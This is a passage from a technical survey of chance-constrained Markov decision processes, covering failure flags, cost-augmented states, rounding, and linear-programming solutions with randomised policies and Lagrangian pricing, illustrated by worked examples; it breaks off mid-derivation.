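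Some tasks need a flag with a third value, such as when a delivery robot must reach a target as well as avoid obstacles. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) use 1 for a run still under way, 2 for one that has reached the target safely and 0 for one that has hit an obstacle before reaching it. A run that still has the value 1 at the end counts as a failure. The values 0 and 2 are both final, so once a robot has reached its target or hit an obstacle, it has no further reason to avoid obstacles unless collisions also appear in its costs.

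### Charging for every unsafe step

Ono and colleagues avoid extra memory by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\Delta$, a stricter condition derived from Boole's inequality. The planner can then subtract $\lambda$ from the reward at every unsafe step and use backward induction on the original states.

Ono and colleagues measure a policy's risk with a quantity they call the risk-to-go, which satisfies

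$$g_k(s)=\mathbf{1}\{s\in F\}+\sum_{s'\in S}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi_k(s)\big)\,g_{k+1}(s').$$

The execution risk obeys the same recursion in safe states, but in an unsafe state it is 1 and the calculation stops. The risk-to-go calculation continues past unsafe states, so its value can exceed 1. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk-to-go is only an upper bound on the failure probability.

In the example with state $m$, the best policy spends an average of $0.1+0.1\times 0.5=0.15$ steps in unsafe states. This is above 0.1, so the policy fails the substitute condition, and the planner again saves nothing.

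Ono and colleagues argue that the loss is small in practice. They tested their algorithm on a path-planning problem with 50 steps and randomly placed obstacles. For a bound of 10%, it returned a policy with a risk-to-go of 8.70%, and 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs failed. For a bound of 1%, the risk-to-go was 0.95% and the failure rate was 0.81%. They attribute the gap between the bound and the risk-to-go to the search for $\lambda$ and the shape of the problem, and only the gap between the risk-to-go and the failure rate to Boole's inequality.

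Dividing 8.70 by 8.05 shows that a failed run spent only about 1.08 steps inside an obstacle on average, which is why the count was so accurate. But the algorithm had selected this policy under a penalty for every unsafe step, which favors policies that leave obstacles quickly. The test does not show how much lower the cost could have been for a policy chosen without that penalty.

### What the flag gains in experiments

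Schmid and colleagues compared the two approaches on three problems. In the table, "safety" is the required probability of a run without failure. The middle column of results shows policies that Schmid and colleagues computed by penalizing every unsafe step but selected by their true failure probability. The last column shows the full method of Ono and colleagues, which penalizes every unsafe step and also uses the expected number of unsafe steps to decide whether a policy is safe enough.

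| Problem | Safety | Flag, one charge | Repeated charge, true failure probability | Repeated charge, Boole's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vehicle problem (cost) | 0.9 | 7,260 | 7,580 | not reported |
| Second vehicle problem (cost) | 0.6 | 4,122 | not reported | 5,822 |
| Second vehicle problem (cost) | 0.1 | 1,522 | 3,330 | 4,113 |
| Fishery (catch) | 0.75 | 130.13 | 121.69 | no feasible policy |

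The first two problems use a simple vehicle model called a unicycle, which moves at constant speed while the controller chooses its heading. Random disturbances push it off course. The cost at each step is the vehicle's squared distance from the centre of a square area, so the vehicle should get to the centre and stay there. To make the computation finite, Schmid and colleagues divided the area into a 50 × 50 grid and allowed eight headings.

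In the first problem, making each policy safe with probability 0.9 required a penalty of 12,645 per failed run with the flag and 8,205 per unsafe step without it. The lower penalty presumably suffices because a failed run often incurs it more than once. Over 150 simulated runs, the flag policy's average cost was about 4% lower.

Schmid and colleagues give no margin of error for that difference, but its direction is certain on the gridded model, because the flag policy is optimal there among all policies that are at least as safe. Once the vehicle enters the unsafe area, the repeated penalty makes it leave as fast as it can. With the flag, staying adds no further penalty, so the vehicle continues through the area if that route has a lower cost.

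This difference matters much more in the second problem, where the unsafe area covers the middle of the square and the lowest-cost states are therefore unsafe. At a safety level of 0.6, the flag reduces the cost by 29% compared with the full method of Ono and colleagues. The chance constraint allows 40% of runs to fail and doesn't limit how long those runs stay in the unsafe area, while their method allows an average of only 0.4 unsafe steps per run.

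At a safety level of 0.1, calculating the failure probability accurately reduces the figure from 4,113 to 3,330 without changing how policies are generated. Reducing it further to 1,522 requires policies that the repeated charge never produces. About 70% of the total loss therefore comes from the choice of policy and 30% from overestimating the risk. Few planners would accept a 90% failure probability, though, so these results are more useful for diagnosing the loss than for estimating typical savings.

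At high safety levels the methods give more similar results, but they can still differ. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with two policies of equal cost over three steps. One becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, so its expected charge is $0.3\lambda$. The other becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2, so its expected charge is $0.2\lambda$. The second policy therefore has the lower expected charge for every $\lambda > 0$, although it fails twice as often. With Δ = 0.15, the method of Ono and colleagues would reject both policies, although the first satisfies the actual constraint.

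The fishery is an extreme case of the same effect. The aim is to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps, with a probability of at least 0.75 that the stock never falls below 13 units. In simulations, a stock that had fallen below 13 almost never recovered, even without fishing. An early collapse therefore incurs the repeated penalty up to 100 times, while a collapse at the last step incurs it only once.

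The policy with the repeated penalty fishes cautiously for most of the period and then deliberately crashes the population near the end. The flag policy is penalized only once, so an early collapse is no worse than a late one. It fishes harder early on, takes all the remaining fish when the stock is in serious danger, and catches about 7% more overall.

This gain comes mainly from applying the failure penalty only once per run. The flag adds hardly any information here, because a collapsed stock almost never recovers and its current size already shows that the run has failed. In the vehicle problems, a run can return to safe ground after failing, so the flag is needed to tell whether the penalty has already been applied.

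### When a failed run has nothing left to lose

Schmid and colleagues describe the policies that their method computes as "controversial". Once a run has failed, the policy ignores safety for the rest of it. In the building, if cooling costs money and comfort appears only in the constraint, the policy may switch the cooling off for the rest of the run after a single hot hour. The policy may also choose an action that causes failure when all safe actions are expensive, because the constraint limits only how often runs fail. In the linear-programming paper, Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour "hedonistic".

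Schmid and colleagues explain that safety and cost matter only on average in this problem, over infinitely many runs from the same starting state. They say it suits applications that return to this state after a fixed number of steps, repeat indefinitely, and are such that the constraint no longer matters once a run has violated it. A factory that makes one batch at a time might qualify, if an overheated batch is worthless and the next one starts afresh. Their own fishery example does not, because a collapsed stock is still collapsed when the next period begins.

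The later experiments in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* show how common deliberate failure can be. A simulated robot had to reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.6, at the lowest possible movement cost. The experiments used the flag method to compute an optimal policy for each of four environments, then simulated each policy 1,000 times. In every environment, failed runs had an average cost below 1, mostly because the robot had stayed near its starting point, while successful runs averaged between 9 and 17.

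In the environment with a narrow gap through the obstacles, a stricter safety requirement only reduced the number of runs in which the robot gave up. The cost of a successful run did not change. Under a policy that minimised the cost of successful runs alone, the robot used the gap as a shortcut. The average cost of a successful run fell from 16.23 to 14.31, but the average over all runs, which the original problem minimises, rose from 9.46 to 11.39.

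Removing the flag would not fix this, because the objective and the constraint create the incentive to fail. Penalizing every unsafe step does not reliably fix it either, as the deliberate collapse of the fishery shows. A planner who cares how long a run stays unsafe can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step and still use the flag to enforce the bound. The penalty can then reflect the actual harm of a longer failure, because it does not also have to keep the failure probability below Δ.

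## Remembering how much cost has accumulated

A failure flag records whether a run has entered an unsafe state. With a cost limit, the policy also needs to account for how close the run is to failing. Suppose two drivers each have 60 minutes to reach the airport, and they arrive at the same junction, one after 20 minutes and the other after 50. Neither has failed, so the flag is the same for both, but they may need to take different roads.

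### A choice that depends on the total

Xu and Mannor give an example with three states. The first step earns +1 or −1 with equal probability and leads to the second state. There the decision-maker chooses between action $a$, which earns 0 for certain, and action $b$, which earns +1 or −2 with equal probability. The run ends in the third state and succeeds if the total reward is at least 0. There are four deterministic policies.

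| Policy | Possible totals | Probability of success | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always $a$ | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always $b$ | 2, 0, −1, −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $a$ after +1, $b$ after −1 | 1, 0, −3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| $b$ after +1, $a$ after −1 | 2, −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

If the first reward is +1, action $a$ guarantees success. If it is −1, $a$ guarantees failure, but $b$ still gives an even chance of success. The first two policies are the only deterministic Markov ones, and both succeed half the time. If the permitted failure probability is Δ = 0.25, only the third policy is feasible. It fails less often than always choosing $a$, but its expected total is lower.

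### Why randomising cannot replace the total

Here a randomised Markov policy cannot do as well as a policy with memory, although it could in the earlier example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$. If a Markov policy takes action $b$ with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $0.5(1-p)+0.5p$, which is 0.5 for every $p$.

Xu and Mannor prove in their Theorem 1 that randomisation never increases the highest achievable probability of reaching a target $G$. Since every randomised policy $\pi$ is equivalent to a mixed one, let $w_i$ be the probability of drawing the deterministic policy $\pi_i$ under it, for $i=1,\dots,N$. If $X_\pi$ is the total reward under $\pi$, then

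$$\Pr(X_\pi\ge G)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\Pr(X_{\pi_i}\ge G)\le\max_i\Pr(X_{\pi_i}\ge G),$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

The same argument works for policies that can use only the state and the time step. The planner can draw an action for every entry of the policy table in advance, which produces a deterministic Markov policy. A run uses only one entry per time step, so drawing early doesn't change the probability of any run. The best randomised Markov policy is therefore no better than the best deterministic one.

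The proof relies on maximising a single quantity. When the planner maximises reward subject to a chance constraint, there may be no single policy in the mixture that both earns enough reward and succeeds often enough. Randomisation can then help even a policy that uses the accumulated cost, as Xu and Mannor note. But Theorem 1 still implies that if any policy satisfies the bound, some deterministic policy does, so considering deterministic policies is enough to determine whether the constrained problem has a solution.

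### Why the total is enough

Xu and Mannor prove in their Theorem 3 that a policy that uses the current state, the time step and the running total of rewards does no better by also remembering its route, the order of the rewards or its past actions. They assume that rewards are integers between $-K$ and $K$. Let $R(r\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ earns $r$.

The augmented state is a pair $(s,x)$, where $x$ is the total so far. It starts at $(s_0,0)$ and has the transition probabilities

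$$\tilde P\big((s',x')\mid(s,x),a\big)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(x'-x\mid s,a).$$

The new process pays nothing until the end of the run, when it pays 1 if $x\ge G$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of reaching the target, and ordinary backward induction can maximise it:

$$W_h(s,x)=\mathbf{1}\{x\ge G\},\qquad W_k(s,x)=\max_{a\in A}\sum_{s'}\sum_{r}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(r\mid s,a)\,W_{k+1}(s',x+r).$$

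In the three-state example, the value of the second state is 1 if the total so far is +1 and 1/2 if it is −1. The value at the start is the average of these, 0.75.

No other memory helps. Under any policy, after any history that ends at step $k$ in state $s$ with total $x$, the probability of success is at most $W_k(s,x)$. This bound holds at the end of the run, where the total alone determines success. If it holds at step $k+1$, then whatever action the policy takes at step $k$, its probability of success is an average of probabilities that are each at most $W_{k+1}(s',x+r)$. The average is therefore at most the sum in the recursion for that action, and so at most the maximum over actions, $W_k(s,x)$. The policy that always takes a maximising action attains this bound using only $k$, $s$ and $x$.

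In software verification research, *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) similarly notes that, for properties that bound the accumulated reward, some optimal deterministic policy needs only the current state and the reward so far. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, use an extended state space for a wider class of objectives, in which the decision-maker evaluates the total cost with an increasing utility function.

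With a chance constraint, adding the running total to the state removes only one of the two obstacles to backward induction. The failure probability becomes the expected value of a function of the final augmented state, as it did with the flag. But the planner still has to decide how to divide the permitted failure probability among branches, which the running total does not determine.

### How large the table becomes

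After $h$ steps, the total cost can be any whole number from $-hK$ to $hK$, so each original state becomes $2hK+1$ augmented states. If costs are never negative, $hK+1$ augmented states are enough. Xu and Mannor test their method on a machine-replacement problem with four states, 20 steps and costs of at most 5, which gives only 404 augmented states. They computed a policy for each cost limit from 5 to 9 and simulated each one 1,000 times. Each policy had the best chance of staying within its own limit.

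The table grows much faster when the numbers are large. Suppose the road map has 20 junctions, a journey has up to 30 links and each link takes at most 60 minutes. In whole minutes, there are 1,801 possible totals and 36,020 augmented states. Using milliseconds for the same map increases the longest link time from two digits to seven, but it produces 108,000,001 totals and more than two billion augmented states.

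The algorithm is therefore pseudo-polynomial, because its running time is polynomial in $h$, $|S|$, $|A|$ and $K$, but not in the number of digits of $K$.

Some of these states are unnecessary. If costs are never negative, a run that exceeds the limit $d$ stays above it, and the size of the overrun doesn't affect the constraint. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) therefore merges all totals above the limit into one value. With a single whole-number limit, only $d+2$ values remain (0 to $d$, and "over"). The driver with a 60-minute limit needs 62 values per junction instead of 1,801. With a limit of zero, the two remaining values, "0" and "over", are the failure flag.

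This merging would be wrong in the three-state example, because a run can recover from a total of −1. It also helps less when there are several costs to track, since three separate totals, each with a limit of 60, need up to $62^3=238{,}328$ combinations per state.

The planner can also leave out totals that no run can reach. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) notes that the accumulated reward can only take values that are sums of the individual rewards. With only three different costs, a 30-step run has at most 496 possible totals, however large the costs are, because the total depends only on how often each cost occurs.

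But in some problems almost nothing can be left out. Suppose a run has 40 steps, numbered from 0 to 39, and step $k$ costs either 0 or $2^k$. The total can then be any whole number from 0 to $2^{40}-1$, which is about 1.1 trillion possible values, although writing down all the non-zero costs takes only 820 binary digits.

### Rounding the rewards

When rewards are not whole numbers, the total may take too many values to list in a table. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), for example, each cost is between 0 and 1, and the total at step $t$ can be anywhere from 0 to $t$.

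Xu and Mannor solve this problem by rounding every reward down to a multiple of a grid size $\delta$. Each reward loses less than $\delta$, so the rounded total $\hat X$ of a run is never above the true total $X$ and is less than $h\delta$ below it. For every policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$\Pr(X_\pi\ge G+h\delta)\le\Pr(\hat X_\pi\ge G)\le\Pr(X_\pi\ge G).$$

Backward induction on the rounded process finds a policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the middle probability. Setting $\delta=\varepsilon/h$ gives their Theorem 4:

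$$\Pr(X_\pi\ge G+\varepsilon)\le\Pr(X_{\hat\pi}\ge G)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The computed policy is at least as likely to reach the target as any policy is to reach a target $\varepsilon$ higher. The table now stores about $2h^2K/\varepsilon$ totals for each state, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ doubles its size.

For the driver, rounding works well. Costs have to be rounded up, and rounding 30 link times up to the next second adds less than 30 seconds in total. With a 60-minute limit and all overruns merged into one value, the table has 3,602 values per junction, compared with about 3.6 million if time were tracked in milliseconds. The resulting policy arrives on time at least as often as any policy could arrive 30 seconds or more before the limit.

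However, Theorem 4 limits the error in the target but not the error in the probability of reaching it. Suppose one policy earns 0.99 on each of three steps and the target is 2.97, so the policy always succeeds. With a grid of 0.1, its rounded total is 2.7, which is below the target. The planner would instead choose a gamble that earns 4 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. This is consistent with Theorem 4 because $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the first policy never reaches 3.27. A grid of 0.01 would avoid the mistake.

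Rounding costs up is safe under a chance constraint, because a policy that satisfies the bound with the rounded costs also satisfies it with the true ones. But rounding up may rule out good policies whose true costs often fall just below the limit.

### Counting down instead of up

The planner can instead record the remaining cost allowance $\theta=d-x$, which gives the same information because $d$ is fixed. This allowance is an amount of cost, whereas the remaining risk budget is a probability.

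This method is older than Xu and Mannor's paper. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* cites a 1993 work by White for it, and Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2014), in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, credit Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) with the problem of maximising the probability of reaching a goal within a cost limit. Hou and colleagues write the recursion as

$$Q(s,\theta)=\max_{a\in A}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q\big(s',\theta-c(s,a,s')\big).$$

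Here $c(s,a,s')$ is the cost of the move from $s$ to $s'$, and $Q$ is 0 if the allowance is negative and 1 at a goal with a non-negative allowance. The state does not include the time step, because a run continues until it reaches a goal.

Hou and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has one action per state. From state 1, the run moves to state 2 at no cost with probability 0.4. Otherwise it returns to the start at a cost of 2, and getting back to state 1 costs another 2. From state 2, it reaches the exit with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to state 1, both at no cost. Leaving through the exit costs 1.

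With an allowance of 4 in state 1, a detour through the start leaves nothing for the exit. The probability of success therefore satisfies $Q=0.4\,(0.3+0.7Q)$, so $Q=1/6$. With an allowance of 5, the detour leaves 1, which is enough for the exit, and the probability rises to 0.306. To calculate this, the planner first needs the probability for an allowance of 1.

The algorithm works in the same order, from an allowance of zero upward. A move with a positive cost leads to a level the algorithm has already solved. Only zero-cost moves can create loops, and they stay within one level, so the algorithm repeats its calculations only for small groups of states. Hou and colleagues tested it on random problems with 10,000 states and costs of up to 100. With the largest limit, a search from the starting state found about 46 million groups of augmented states, or about 4,600 for each original state.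 The level-by-level algorithm took 15 seconds, while standard value iteration, which updates every augmented state in each round, took 941 seconds.

A table of this size is therefore manageable, but memory can still run out. Hou and colleagues also used eight problem domains from a planning competition. In four of them, even the smallest instance did not fit into 8 gigabytes of memory, so they created smaller ones.

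Counting down makes it easy to change the limit, because one table contains the best policy for every limit up to the largest one. A driver whose flight is delayed can look up a different entry. Systems that learn from experience use the same idea. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions Sauté RL, a 2022 method that adds the remaining allowance to the state and is designed to keep the failure probability at zero. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), language-model agents receive their remaining budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software in their input text.

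### Discounted costs over an infinite horizon

If a cost $k$ steps from now counts only $\gamma^k$ times as much, with $\gamma<1$, the planner can measure the allowance in terms of the next step's costs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) divides what is left by the discount factor after each step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\frac{\theta_k-c(S_k,A_k)}{\gamma}.$$

The limit then takes the same form at every step, so the state does not need to include the time. But the allowance is no longer a whole number. With $\gamma=0.9$, a starting allowance of 5 and costs of 0 or 1, the allowance after one step is either 5.56 or 4.44. After two steps there are four possible values, and the number of values can keep doubling with each step.

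*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* makes the table finite by cutting off the run and rounding. For costs between 0 and 1, all costs from step $H$ onward add up to at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The planner chooses $H$ so that this is at most a small reserve $\alpha$, and subtracts the reserve from the limit. With a grid size of $\eta$, the starting allowance and the charge at step $k$ are

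$$b_0=\Big\lfloor\frac{d-\alpha}{\eta}\Big\rfloor,\qquad w_k(s,a)=\Big\lceil\frac{\gamma^k c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big\rceil.$$

The test rounds the allowance down and the charges up. A run that passes has a discounted cost of at most $d-\alpha$ before step $H$ and at most $\alpha$ afterwards, so it stays within the true limit. A run that fails has a true cost above $d-\alpha-H\eta$, so the error affects only runs that finish close to the limit.

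For example, let $\gamma=0.9$, $d=5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the grid size $\eta=0.01$. The paper's formula gives $H=47$, and each state needs 492 allowance values at each step, including one for failure. The test may reject runs that cost between 4.43 and 5. Reducing the grid size to 0.001 raises the lower end to about 4.85 but requires 4,902 values.

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* also cuts off and rounds, but it rounds to the nearest grid point, so errors can go either way. Its algorithm therefore answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a finer grid narrows the range in which it may answer "unknown". The paper explains that removing this range would be difficult because, with one upper and one lower limit, even a process with a single state can require deciding whether some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number.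 When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether an algorithm could always decide this.

### Avoiding most of the table

Recent theoretical work still relies on augmented states. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that the original state, the time step and the remaining allowance are sufficient in a related problem with uncertain transition probabilities, but states that the computation depends on the size of the augmented space. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* shows that the number of samples needed for learning does not grow in proportion to the table, although planning time may.

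Moreira, Delgado and de Barros (2018), in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process with limited budget*, reduce the computation without giving up exactness. They consider only allowances that some combination of costs can produce, and they stop early once a larger allowance no longer helps. If $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost, they can stop at the first allowance $\theta$ for which

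$$Q(s,\theta)=Q(s,\theta-c_{\max})\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

A larger allowance never reduces the probability of success, so all the levels in between have the same values. The next level depends only on these levels and on zero-cost moves within itself, so it has the same values, as does every later level.

Their third technique is to describe each state by a set of yes-or-no variables instead of listing the states one by one. They store the probabilities in a decision diagram, a graph that represents states with equal values together. In a navigation problem, Hou and colleagues' algorithm could handle grids of up to 16 × 16. Adding early stopping and restricting the allowances increased this to 128 × 128, and adding decision diagrams increased it to 512 × 512.

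In *Efficient algorithms for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with limited budget*, Moreira, Delgado and colleagues (2021) again report solving problems up to 1,000 times larger without losing optimality. The gain depends heavily on the problem. In the 2018 tests on a network of computers, the largest network solved grew only from 7 machines to 12. If each machine is either running or down, the number of states grew by a factor of 32, from 128 to 4,096. Neither technique changes the worst case, in which nearly every total is possible and few states have equal values.

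Another approach leaves the total out of the state. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) uses objectives based on an exponential function of the total. Because $e^{\beta(x+y)}=e^{\beta x}e^{\beta y}$, the total so far only multiplies the objective by a constant and does not affect the best action. The paper computes the optimal policies for all values of $\beta$ and uses them to approximate the best probability of reaching a target. They report that the approximations are tight, but this cannot hold for every problem. In Xu and Mannor's example, any Markov policy found this way succeeds with probability 0.5, while the best policy achieves 0.75.

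How much it helps to remember the accumulated cost also depends on the constraint. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares policies that use only the state with policies that also use the rank of the accumulated cost within its distribution. Its ten-step example limits the average cost to 15, either over all runs or over only the worst ones. When the limit applies to all runs, both kinds of policy earn 15.00. When it applies to the worst half, the policies with memory earn 14.40 and the others earn 12.07. For the worst tenth, the figures are 13.93 and 9.40.

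## Randomised policies and the case that linear programming solves

A deterministic policy in the three-state example must take each risk entirely or not at all, which makes the choice a knapsack problem. A randomised policy can take a risk with some probability, which is like packing part of an item. If the state also carries the right record, we can find the best randomised policy by solving a linear program. A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

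### The linear program

When failure means entering an unsafe state, the right record to keep is the failure flag $b$, which shows whether the run has already failed. Let $z=(s,b)$, where $s$ is the state, and let $f(z,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in $z$ causes the run's first failure, which is zero if the run has already failed. If the run starts in a safe state, its failure probability is the expected sum of $f(Z_k,A_k)$ over all steps, so the problem is a constrained Markov decision process.

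Expected reward is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities, because the probability of a run is a product of them. The linear program uses a different set of variables, the occupancy measure:

$$y_k(z,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(Z_k=z,\ A_k=a).$$

This is the probability that the run is in $z$ at step $k$ and the policy takes action $a$ there. As Denardo notes, two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward, whatever the rewards are. The program is

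$$\max_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\sum_{z,a} r(z,a)\,y_k(z,a),$$

where the run must start in $z_0$,

$$\sum_a y_0(z,a)=\mathbf 1\{z=z_0\},$$

the probability of being in each later state must equal the probability that flows into it,

$$\sum_a y_{k+1}(z',a)=\sum_{z,a}\tilde P(z'\mid z,a)\,y_k(z,a),$$

and the failure probability must respect the bound,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\sum_{z,a} f(z,a)\,y_k(z,a)\le\Delta .$$

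To turn a solution into a policy, the planner divides: in $z$ at step $k$, the policy takes action $a$ with probability $y_k(z,a)/\sum_{a'}y_k(z,a')$.

Further memory cannot improve on this policy. The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy also satisfies the constraints, because the next augmented state depends only on the current augmented state and action. Dividing as above then gives a policy without the extra memory that has the same occupancy measure, and so the same reward and failure probability. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, prove a similar result for expected total costs over an infinite horizon. Under technical conditions, they show that the linear program has the same optimal value as the control problem, and that if the linear program has an optimal solution, some randomised policy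 that uses only the state is optimal.

The earlier problem with ten states, two of them unsafe, has 18 augmented states. With two actions and ten steps, the linear program has only 360 variables and 181 constraints, although there are $2^{180}$ deterministic policies that use the flag. For unsafe-state failure, computing the best randomised policy therefore takes polynomial time.

Some optimal policy also needs randomness in at most one augmented state at one step, where it chooses between two actions. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints. Here there is one flow constraint for each combination of step and augmented state that the run can reach, plus the bound on failure. Each reachable combination needs at least one positive variable for its action, so at most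 one is left over to give some combination a second action. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* similarly proves that, for infinite horizons with discounting and $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one.

### A price for each unit of risk

In the three-state example, let $y_i$ be the probability that the run reaches state $i$ and takes the risk there. With Δ = 1/6, the program reduces to

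$$\max\ 60y_1+100y_2+120y_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.1y_1+0.2y_2+0.3y_3\le\tfrac16,\quad 0\le y_i\le\tfrac13 .$$

This is a knapsack problem with items that can be cut, so the planner fills it in order of reward per unit of failure probability. The ratios are 600 in state 1, 500 in state 2 and 400 in state 3. Always taking the risk in states 1 and 2 uses 0.1 of the permitted 0.167. The rest is enough to take the risk in state 3 with probability 2/3. The expected reward is

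$$\tfrac13\big(60+100+\tfrac23\cdot 120\big)=80,$$

compared with 73.3 for the best deterministic policy.

The Lagrange multiplier of the failure bound is 400, the ratio in the state where the planner had to cut risk. It is the rate at which the expected reward rises with Δ, so raising Δ by 0.01 adds 4, as long as state 3 still has risk left to take. Below Δ = 0.1, where the planner would be cutting risk in state 2 or state 1, the same increase adds more.

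With this price, the planner can choose the action in each state separately, without knowing what the policy does in the others or how much of Δ remains, because the price already reflects the value of using risk elsewhere. The price is below the ratios in states 1 and 2, so the risk is worthwhile there. It equals the ratio in state 3, which leaves the planner indifferent, so the probability of 2/3 has to come from the bound.

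The exchange rate between reward and risk has to be the same in every state because a randomised policy can move risk between states in any amount. The deterministic policy that earns 73.3 takes the risk in state 3, where it earns 400 per unit of risk, but not in state 1, where it would earn 600. Taking the risk in state 1, and offsetting it by taking the risk in state 3 only two thirds of the time, gains 20 and loses 13.3. A deterministic policy cannot make this exchange because it would have to give up the risk in state 3 altogether.

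A fixed price also removes the time inconsistency, because a planner who reaches state 3 and keeps the price at 400 has no reason to change the original policy.

### The same program for cost limits

For cost-overrun failure, the augmented state contains the accumulated cost instead of a flag, and a run fails if its final total is over the limit. Xu and Mannor use this construction in their Theorem 5. Their process gives two rewards at the end of the run, one equal to the total $x$ and one equal to 1 if $x$ has reached the target $G$. The expected values of these rewards are the objective and the probability in the constraint, so a linear program solves the problem exactly. Some optimal policy uses only the state, the time step and the total, but it may have to randomise.

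Their three-state example with rewards of +1, −1 and −2 shows why. Suppose the total must be at least zero with probability 0.6. The only deterministic policy that achieves this takes action $b$ just after a first reward of −1, and its expected total is −0.25. If the policy instead takes $b$ with probability 0.4 after that reward, it succeeds with probability exactly 0.6 and its expected total rises to −0.1.

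The running time is polynomial in the number of augmented states and therefore pseudo-polynomial. Xu and Mannor prove that the cost-overrun problem is NP-hard for randomised policies as well, so randomisation does not remove the dependence on the size of the numbers.

### Mixed policies and the duality gap

Each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point on a graph with failure probability on one axis and expected reward on the other. The three-state example has eight such points. A mixed policy's failure probability and expected reward are weighted averages of those of the deterministic policies it mixes, so mixed policies fill the convex hull of the points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Schmid and colleagues prove that this also holds for continuous states and actions.

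The upper edge of this region gives the best reward for each failure probability. In the example, straight lines connect four policies along this edge: no risk, risk in state 1, risk in states 1 and 2, and risk in all three. The best deterministic policy for Δ = 1/6 lies below the edge. The mixture directly above it follows the third of the four policies with probability 1/3 and the fourth with probability 2/3. It earns 80, the same as the policy that flips a coin only on reaching state 3.

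Every point on the edge lies on a line between the points of two deterministic policies, so an optimal mixed policy needs at most two of them. Schmid and colleagues state that two are enough for every point of the region. This is too strong when there are finitely many policies, because the lines between their points cannot fill an area. Eight points, for example, have only 28 such lines. This does not affect their method, which needs only points on the edge.

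*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses randomised policies throughout, because deterministic ones may miss some of the best trade-offs between several objectives.

The geometry also shows why backward induction with a penalty $\lambda$ can fail to find the best deterministic policy. The method amounts to sliding a line of slope $\lambda$ down from above until it touches the region. The line can touch a corner or an entire side of the upper edge, but never a point below that edge.

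Let $R(\pi)$ and $\rho(\pi)$ be the expected reward and failure probability of policy $\pi$. The Lagrangian dual problem is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \big[R(\pi)+\lambda\big(\Delta-\rho(\pi)\big)\big].$$

The dual value is never below the best reward that the constraint allows. The difference between the two is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero. In the example, the minimum is at $\lambda=400$ and the dual value is 80. This value is the same whether or not the planner may use mixed policies, because some deterministic policy always attains the inner maximum. There is no gap for mixed policies, but restricting the planner to deterministic policies leaves a gap of 6.7, which is the reward the planner loses by not randomising.

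### Searching for the price

Schmid and colleagues find $\lambda$ by bisection. A higher price never makes the optimal policy riskier, so the planner can start with a price that is too low and one that is high enough, and repeatedly halve the interval between them. The search starts at zero and

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{safest}}}{\Delta-\rho_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest reward without a constraint, and $R_{\text{safest}}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are the reward and failure probability of the safest policy. At this price, any policy that exceeds the bound does worse than the safest one. In the three-state example, $\lambda_{\max}=93.3/(1/6)=560$.

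The first midpoint is 280. At this price the policy takes every risk and fails with probability 0.2, so 280 becomes the new lower end. The next midpoint is 420, where the policy takes the risk in states 1 and 2 only. It fails with probability 0.1, so 420 becomes the new upper end. After each round the algorithm mixes the policies from the two ends so that the failure probability is exactly Δ. Let $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ be the ends, $R_-$ and $R_+$ the rewards of their policies, and $\rho_-$ and $\rho_+$ their failure probabilities. The safer policy gets the weight

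$$p=\frac{\rho_--\Delta}{\rho_--\rho_+}.$$

Here $p=1/3$, so the algorithm has found the optimal mixture after two rounds.

It cannot know this yet, but it can calculate how far from optimal the mixture could be. Let $R^*$ be the best reward that the constraint allows. Each policy is optimal at its own price, which gives two upper limits:

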